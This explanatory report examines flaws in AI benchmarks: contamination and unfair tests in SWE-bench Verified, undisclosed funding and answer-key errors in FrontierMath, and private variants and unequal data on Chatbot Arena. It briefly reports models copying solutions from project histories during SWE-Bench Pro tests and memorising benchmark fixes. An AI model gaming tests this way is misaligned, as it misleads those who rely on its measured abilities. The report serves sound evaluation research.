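The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the resulting task described only one of them but tested all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

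OpenAI audited only 138 tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If the audit's reviewers were right, 16% is the minimum for the whole benchmark, because the other 362 tasks were not audited. All 82 had passed screening by three reviewers in 2024.

Unfair tests should lower scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The benchmark's two defects therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that a model working only from the description would fail.

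Later scores also suggest memorization. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, put the top score at 93.9% in kmdupree's Hacker News thread, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from a project's conventions, or the reviewers may have been too strict in judging tasks flawed, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation.

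OpenAI looked directly for memorised tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and could adapt its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short snippet of the description.

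OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks in training, but did not publish how many. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells models that competed on this benchmark, but it found the first evidence of contamination in its own model, which counts in its favour.

### How answers reach a model

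Contamination is simplest when the training data contains a verbatim copy of the benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3. They could check because Olmo 3's developers publish their training data. The developers have since corrected the error.

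A model can learn the answers to SWE-bench without seeing the benchmark. Once developers accept a fix, it becomes part of the project's code, so a model that trains on a recent copy of a source project such as Django also trains on the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. More than 85% of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the projects. Release notes and discussions can also describe the fixes.

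Training data can also contain reworded versions of the same problem. A programming exercise might reappear with new variable names, a different story or a more general form, and a model that learns to solve the reworded version can solve the original. Developers sometimes produce such variants deliberately, because rewording existing text is an easy way to make more training data.

Finally, a model can look up the answer during the test. A software project normally comes with its history of changes, which includes the fix unless the tester deletes it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing all history after the issue and blocking network access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from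 the projects' histories.

Researchers disagree about whether hints in the issue count as leaks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 32.67% of successful repairs had the solution in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest a fix. Their reply is fairly convincing for ranking models, because a hint that every model receives makes the task easier without favouring a model that has seen the task before.

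### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues call reworded or equivalent problems semantic duplicates, and training on them soft contamination. They searched for these duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. They converted each passage and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An AI judge then decided, for the closest matches, whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

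They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming competition problems in CodeForces. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged, so the true shares are probably higher.

They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in each of three benchmarks and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with ranges covering several ways of rewording the problems.

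| Training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no duplicates | 66.0 (both halves) | 66.0 (both halves) | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MBPP, no duplicates | 46.4 (both halves) | 46.4 (both halves) | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
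| ZebraLogic, no duplicates | 36.9 (both halves) | 36.9 (both halves) | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR questions whose duplicates it had never seen, but not on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model got better at the benchmark but not at the broader skill. The evidence that the broader skill did not improve is weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related benchmark to begin with. On MBPP, by contrast, semantic duplicates also raised the score on the related benchmark. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and one combination of changes made performance worse.

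A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They applied that rate to half of MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. Compared with clean training, this raised scores on the other half of MuSR by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The gap for Olmo 3 was partly due to the cleanly trained model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

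The dose is realistic for MBPP, whose short exercises resemble many others online. It may be far too high for benchmarks with unusual problems, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiments did not include SWE-bench, so they cannot show how much soft contamination raised its scores. But MuSR was one of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where a gain of 10 points on one test would add 1.7 points to an unweighted average.

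### What each check catches and misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for passages that match the test. GPT-3's filter looked for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments, and GPT-4's for matching strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch verbatim copies but miss most reworded ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on their semantic duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5%. All the methods combined removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of those from MBPP. Outsiders generally cannot run these searches because most developers keep their training data secret.

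Outsiders can instead compare a model's repair with the original fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduced a newer coding benchmark, took the number of added lines that two patches shared and divided it by the number of distinct added lines across both. Successful repairs averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. These averages are well short of verbatim copying, but *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that they do not rule out memorization. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can arrive at the original fix by understanding the issue, or remember the fix and write it differently.

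It is much stronger evidence if a model can reproduce a fix from the task identifier alone. An identifier such as django__django-11099 contains the project name and a number but doesn't describe the bug, so a model that responds with the correct fix must have seen it somewhere. A failure proves little, because the model may remember enough to help with a repair without being able to recite it, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. A success also doesn't show how much the memory raised the model's score.

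A canary string is a unique, random sequence that benchmark creators put in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on one. OpenAI recommends strict use of canaries, but they only work on copies that still contain the string. Django's code never contained one, so a canary in the SWE-bench files could not have kept Django's fixes out of training data.

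A model that does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty has probably seen the old ones, so comparing the two can detect contamination without access to the training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a related method that hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Three frontier models succeeded much less often on the paper's new questions than on existing benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used the same method and flagged an average of 72.5% of sampled questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. That figure may be too high, because it counts partial matches, and a model can sometimes guess part of a plausible wrong answer.

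The MuSR results show that testing a model on fresh questions can fail to reveal soft contamination. If soft contamination helps with every question in a benchmark's style, it will also make new questions in that style easier, and the model's scores on the original and new questions will differ little or not at all. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the model's score on a different benchmark from the same field, one on which it scores well above chance.

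*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats the original defence of SWE-bench, that contamination had limited impact because newer issues were no harder than older ones. That comparison was reasonable evidence when some issues were newer than the models' training data. It can't show whether contamination affected a model trained in 2025, which could have seen the fix for every issue in a collection that ended in 2023.

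### Rankings and indices that used the score

The Epoch Capabilities Index still includes SWE-bench Verified, even though Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Like broken questions, contamination would do the index little harm if it affected every model equally. It would do more harm if one developer's models had memorised more of the tasks than the rest. Uneven memorisation could also explain why Claude scored better than predicted, which Ho and colleagues attribute to specialisation, though there is no evidence that Claude had seen more of the tasks.

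Epoch AI corrects for errors in some benchmarks by rescaling scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It did this for the first version of FrontierMath, whose answer key had errors. This works only if no model can pass a broken task. If 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are broken, which is OpenAI's minimum figure, the method would turn a score of 93.9% into 112%.

No publisher of a composite index appears to have recomputed its past results without SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI retired it. On 12 February 2026, 11 days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models on the benchmark to use a better scaffold, and scores rose significantly. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

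OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, began tracking it on its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the 731 public tasks, in four programming languages, that the data company Scale AI released. But Scale AI had built the tasks much as SWE-bench Verified was built, from past changes to software projects and their accompanying tests. The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

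In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required unstated details. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. An index that included both benchmarks would have given these shared faults double weight.

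### Audit trails and the order of models

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, a published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a score for those alone. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what was in it.

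OpenAI's conduct shows why such a record matters. It published its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but in 2026 it did not publish which tasks had failed its audits, so nobody else can remove exactly those tasks and recalculate a ranking. A record would not catch every flaw, since 82 flawed tasks got through despite the 2024 ratings. Publishing the hidden requirements would also give future models more answers to memorise. A plain list of sound and flawed tasks would avoid most of that risk and still let others recompute the scores.

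Audits can start with automated screening instead of expensive human review. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with each question before a person checks it. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method would be less useful for flawed tasks that models pass from memory, because it looks for unusual failures.

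A flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly, which is often all a buyer wants. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing tasks whose fixes the models had probably seen. They first checked whether a model could complete rare snippets of a project's code, then whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. For most of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7% and the tenth system's from 70.4% to 62.1%, but the order stayed the same.

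The gap between first and tenth place, however, grew from 8.4 points to 12.6. Part of the fall in scores was due to harder tasks rather than contamination. About 14% of the remaining tasks would take an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. If the leader had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on this harder mix, so the mix accounts for more than half of its drop. For the tenth system, it accounts for about 3 points of the 8-point drop.

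The ranking was less stable on the Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark that Wu and colleagues also tested. A system using OpenAI's o1 overtook two others once the suspect tasks were removed. But its new score was based on only 14 solved tasks out of 71, so chance could explain the change.

Wu and colleagues also found that removing suspect tasks lowered the 2023 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 42.5%, but the newest 2025 models' scores by only about 5%. They conclude that newer models rely less on memory. OpenAI says that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. Both could be right, because newer models may solve most of the tasks without memory but still need it for the last few points, where many of the remaining tasks have unfair tests. The leading models differ by only those few points, so the benchmark is more useful for telling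 a strong model from a weak one than for identifying the best.

Even a correct ranking does not show how useful the models are. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review repairs from Epoch AI's runs that had passed the tests. The repairs covered 95 of the 500 tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

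## FrontierMath: a funder with access and an answer key with errors

SWE-bench Verified leaked because its tasks came from public software projects. Epoch AI tried to avoid this with FrontierMath by commissioning new mathematics problems and keeping nearly all of them secret. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians took part. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a matrix, that a program can check. Someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, none of the six leading models it tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

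The completed first version had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research-level. Epoch AI published 12 problems as samples, leaving 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a single answer, which a script marks right or wrong.

### The undisclosed funder

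When the benchmark launched, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

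A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the secrecy about the arrangement had been a mistake. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. It later conceded that its contract would have let it tell all of them that a lab was paying.

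Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter wanted this in writing. A contributor answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders could not check it and companies often fail to notice what they are training on. Other commenters worried more that OpenAI could repeatedly run experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. The promise might not cover this use, and OpenAI's rivals could not do the same.

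Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's o3 score was genuine and saw no reason for the company to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on held-out problems, which it was still developing. Besiroglu had written about the held-out set as if it already existed.

### OpenAI's scores and Epoch AI's

OpenAI announced that o3 scored 25.2% on the 180 problems that existed in late November 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test because the model was not yet available.

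The smaller o3-mini allows a more direct comparison, since both OpenAI and Epoch AI reported results for it with high reasoning effort. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch AI staff member gave Epoch's own result as 11%. The commenter noted that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more.

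Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, may have given the model more computing time, and tested on the 180 earlier problems instead of the 290 later ones. If the later set included the earlier one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap for o3-mini. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers, which is 20% of 290. Even if o3-mini had solved all ten sample problems that Epoch AI excluded, the score without them would be about 17%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from computing time and software.

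Both can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI raised its limit on text tenfold. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so a system that makes many attempts and chooses well among them could score much higher than it would with a single attempt. In o3's case, the developer could also have changed the model between announcing it and releasing it.

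Similar gaps occur where the developer has no stake in the test. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. The gap on FrontierMath is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI did anything improper, though this doesn't rule it out. The gap is a good reason not to rank one company's own score against scores that Epoch AI measured for others. By 2026 the two sources could agree. Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the same figure, though OpenAI may have copied it.

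### What the held-out problems can detect

If OpenAI's models have learned the solutions that OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and has not seen the other 20.

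| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the result is also only weak evidence that there was no over-fitting. Both models did about 30 points better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, which suggests that those problems may be easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide an advantage from OpenAI's access to the other problems. Running a rival's model on the same two groups would separate the explanations. If Claude did 50 points better on the held-out problems, compared with 30 for OpenAI, OpenAI's access would look more suspicious.

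In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI chose the held-out solutions at random, so the held-out problems should be about as difficult as those whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error is about 15 points. The results are consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Even an equal split of the 290 problems would leave a margin of about 12 points, so a held-out set of this size can reveal only a large leak.

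### From 1 error in 20 to 42%

Errors in the problems were the more damaging fault. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI cited an initial estimate of 7% for the error rate and used 10% as a cautious figure.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, one with a grading error and one with a mistake in the question. It also corrected one of the public sample problems, where an error in the question meant that it did not match the answer key. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

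On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. In version 2, released on 12 June, it fixed 123 problems and dropped 5 in Tiers 1–3, and fixed 12 and dropped 7 in Tier 4. In total, it fixed or dropped 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

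Epoch AI does not explain in its notices what the AI checked, but Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) describe a similar project in more detail in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. They collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians and used a language model to review each submission for mathematical typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. The model flagged 16 possible problems, which the organisers raised with the contributors, leading to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and three removals. Later rounds of testing exposed four more wrong answers. The contributors changed three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given, and the fourth to something else.

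Epoch AI's first estimate of the error rate, 1 in 20, was low partly because it apparently counted only wrong answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, the second reviewers looked at 35 problems and found two wrong answers (5.7%), six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Including the missing assumptions, which can leave a problem without a unique answer, would raise the rate to 23% if none of these faults overlapped.

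The reviewers probably missed many errors as well. They found two wrong answers in a sample of 35 problems. If 42% of problems had errors and the reviewers caught them all, the chance of finding so few would be less than one in 500,000. Checking a problem that takes days to solve can also take days, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept the same wrong step. If the sample was typical, the reviewers found only about one in seven of the errors that the later review would have found in it. However, the sample came from an early version, and the problems added later may have been worse.

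### Scores before and after the correction

When Epoch AI released version 2, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported higher scores across the board and similar rankings. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), from the consultancy blog Digital Applied, collected several scores from before and after the release, taking the later ones from an outside leaderboard. The table adds earlier scores for GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI's launch announcement and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

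| System | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% |

The AI co-mathematician is a Google system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI entered the problems itself for the version 1 test, so that the developers never saw them. The system led GPT-5.5 Pro by four problems on version 1, but it had no computing limit there, unlike the other models. On version 2 it trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by one problem, a gap well within the margin of error.

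Corrections do not explain all of GPT-5.5 Pro's improvement on Tier 4. It went from 19 correct answers out of 48 to 32 out of 41, a gain of 13, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. At least one of the new correct answers must therefore come from luck or different settings, and probably several do, because the model is unlikely to have solved every corrected problem. In Tiers 1–3, it gained about 98 correct answers, and the 123 corrections there could explain all of them.

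These gains are also relevant to OpenAI's access. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have lost points whenever Epoch AI replaced a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 35 points in Tiers 1–3, which is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI used the problems to guide development.

Physics benchmarks have had similar errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports that experts who audited 152 cases from three benchmarks blamed the models for only four and the questions or graders for the rest. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had almost equal average scores before the audit, and both were far too low. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%.

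### Errors in level and errors in order

An error in level makes scores too high or too low without changing which model is ahead. An error in order puts the wrong model ahead. A faulty answer key mostly causes the first kind. Suppose a share f of the problems is faulty, no model can pass a faulty problem, and the faults are equally common among easy and hard problems. Then:

measured score = (1 − f) × true score

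In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems (about 43%) were faulty. If models got no credit on those problems, one that could solve 88% of sound problems would score about 50%, and one that could solve 60% would score about 34%. The predicted 50% is close to the 52.4% that GPT-5.5 Pro scored on version 1. Under this assumption, the faulty problems lower every score by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

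Comparing rankings could not have exposed this fault, because FrontierMath would have agreed with other mathematics benchmarks about as well with 43% of its problems broken as with none. In a composite such as the Epoch index, the broken problems would mostly look like extra difficulty. Comparing the models' answers to individual problems would have been more useful. If a random guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, two models that independently give the same large number are unlikely to have done so by luck. When that number differs from the answer key, either both models made the same mistake or the problem contains an error.

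Errors in the level of scores mislead people who want to know how much AI can do. In October 2025 Epoch AI combined its runs of all models and found that they had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. GPT-5's gains from repeated attempts had nearly stopped after 32 attempts, and another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no correct answers. Epoch AI estimated that many more runs would solve at most 70% of the problems. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for current models.

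Version 2 suggests that errors in the answer key probably explain much of the models' apparent limit. Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, which is also 57%. The exact match is partly a coincidence, because models can sometimes pass a faulty problem.

The same article cited a projection that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. On version 1, the highest score in OpenAI's April comparison was 52.4%, so the forecast seemed too optimistic. But on version 2, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by 12 June. A government relying on version 1 would have waited too long if it planned to act once models passed 60%, and a company using those scores to decide whether AI could do a mathematical task might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't.

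Someone choosing between two models can often tolerate scores that are too high or too low, as long as the models are ranked correctly. Privileged access, leaked answers and settings that suit one developer's model can all make the ranking wrong, because they help some models more than others. Comparing OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini with Epoch AI's scores for its rivals would also have produced a wrong ranking.

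Faulty problems can also change the models' ranking somewhat. They shrink the gaps between models and leave fewer working problems to separate them. They also lower the strongest models' scores the most, since a weak model would have failed a hard problem anyway. When Epoch AI fixed the two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, only OpenAI models' scores rose.

### How well the remedies work

Disclosure is easy, and Epoch AI has become better at it. It states that xAI paid for its evaluation of Grok 4, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* begins with a note that Google commissioned the work. Disclosure helps readers see which way a bias might run, but it does not remove the bias, and disclosing OpenAI's funding did not reveal the faulty problems. Held-out problems protect better against misuse of access, especially in Tier 4, where OpenAI has neither the held-out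 questions nor their solutions. In Tiers 1–3 it has the held-out questions and could have them solved.

AI-assisted review found far more errors than the second human reviews had. Its main weakness is that the reviewing model may share mistakes with the models under test. It could then recommend replacing a correct answer with a wrong one that many models give, which would raise scores and look like a successful correction. Human checking is therefore essential, but it does not catch everything. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) started from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that others had already verified, and its expert reviewers still found wrong answers in 15 of the 182 problems they kept. Correcting those answers changed 11 of the strongest model's results from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

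Version numbers let readers tell whether a score changed because the model improved or because the test did, but only if their source includes them. Epoch AI keeps the old scores on a separate page and publishes a list of changes. It gave the benchmark a new version number in November 2025, when it increased the text limit tenfold. It retested only a selection of recent models, so older scores still reflect the smaller limit.

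Recent results suggest that few errors remain in Tier 4. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on it, according to LLM Reference. OpenAI has access to many of the problems, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 score of 95% is stronger evidence, because a model without that access could hardly match many wrong answers. These scores also mean that Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models.

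Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that needs no answer key, because models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. If the Lean translation of a problem is wrong, a model can still write a valid proof of the wrong statement. AI translated 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warns that those translations may contain errors.

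## Chatbot Arena: private trials, unequal data and votes that can be bought

Chatbot Arena has no answer key either. Visitors to its website type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better answer or call a tie. The site then names the two models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several other universities launched it in May 2023. They later renamed it LMArena, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. Because visitors keep submitting new prompts, the site has no fixed set of questions that could leak.

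### How votes become ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each competitor i a strength β_i:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

This is the logistic function from the Epoch index, with an opponent in place of a test. The Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a more readable scale:

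rating = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. Each winner has odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a lead of about 70 points. A is therefore 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never met. This assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. If A beat B mostly on English prompts and B beat C mostly on programming, the prediction for A against C could be far off.

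Ratings also have a margin of error. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win share has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each percentage point of win share corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is about 347/√n. After 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points.

### Private variants and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena battles (pairs of answers put to a vote), covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclose this conflict of interest and say they began investigating because the Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

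"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that some providers were testing many versions of an unreleased model under codenames, seeing the scores privately and publishing only the score they preferred. To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

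These attributions are estimates, because a model can name the wrong developer, and another company's model built on Llama may call itself Llama. Of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, 14 named Meta or Llama in more than 20 replies each, but seven did so in four or fewer. Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

Llama 4's entry also showed that a leaderboard score can belong to a different model from the one the public gets. Meta had entered a version customised to win human votes. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" and added the released version separately.

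Private testing also gives providers data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena receives the prompts visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. They put the combined share of 83 open-weight models at 29.7%, and that of another 41 models with fully open licences at 8.9%.

Comparing two companies against 83 models exaggerates the gap, because each company had many models in the Arena. The same figures imply that 119 proprietary models shared 61.4% of the data, so the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much as the average open one. But the estimate leaves out private variants, so companies that tested many of them probably received more data than estimated.

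Some models also appeared far more often than others. The highest daily share of battles was 34% for OpenAI and Google, but 3.4% for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Because Singh and colleagues sampled only about 150 battles a day, these maximums tend to be too high, especially for providers with many models, but chance alone could not produce a tenfold gap.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a small model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. An AI judge then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of up to 112%. The size of the relative gain depends on the opponent. The full improvement equals about 204 rating points, which would raise the win rate from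 50% to 76% against an opponent evenly matched with the first version, a relative gain of 53%.

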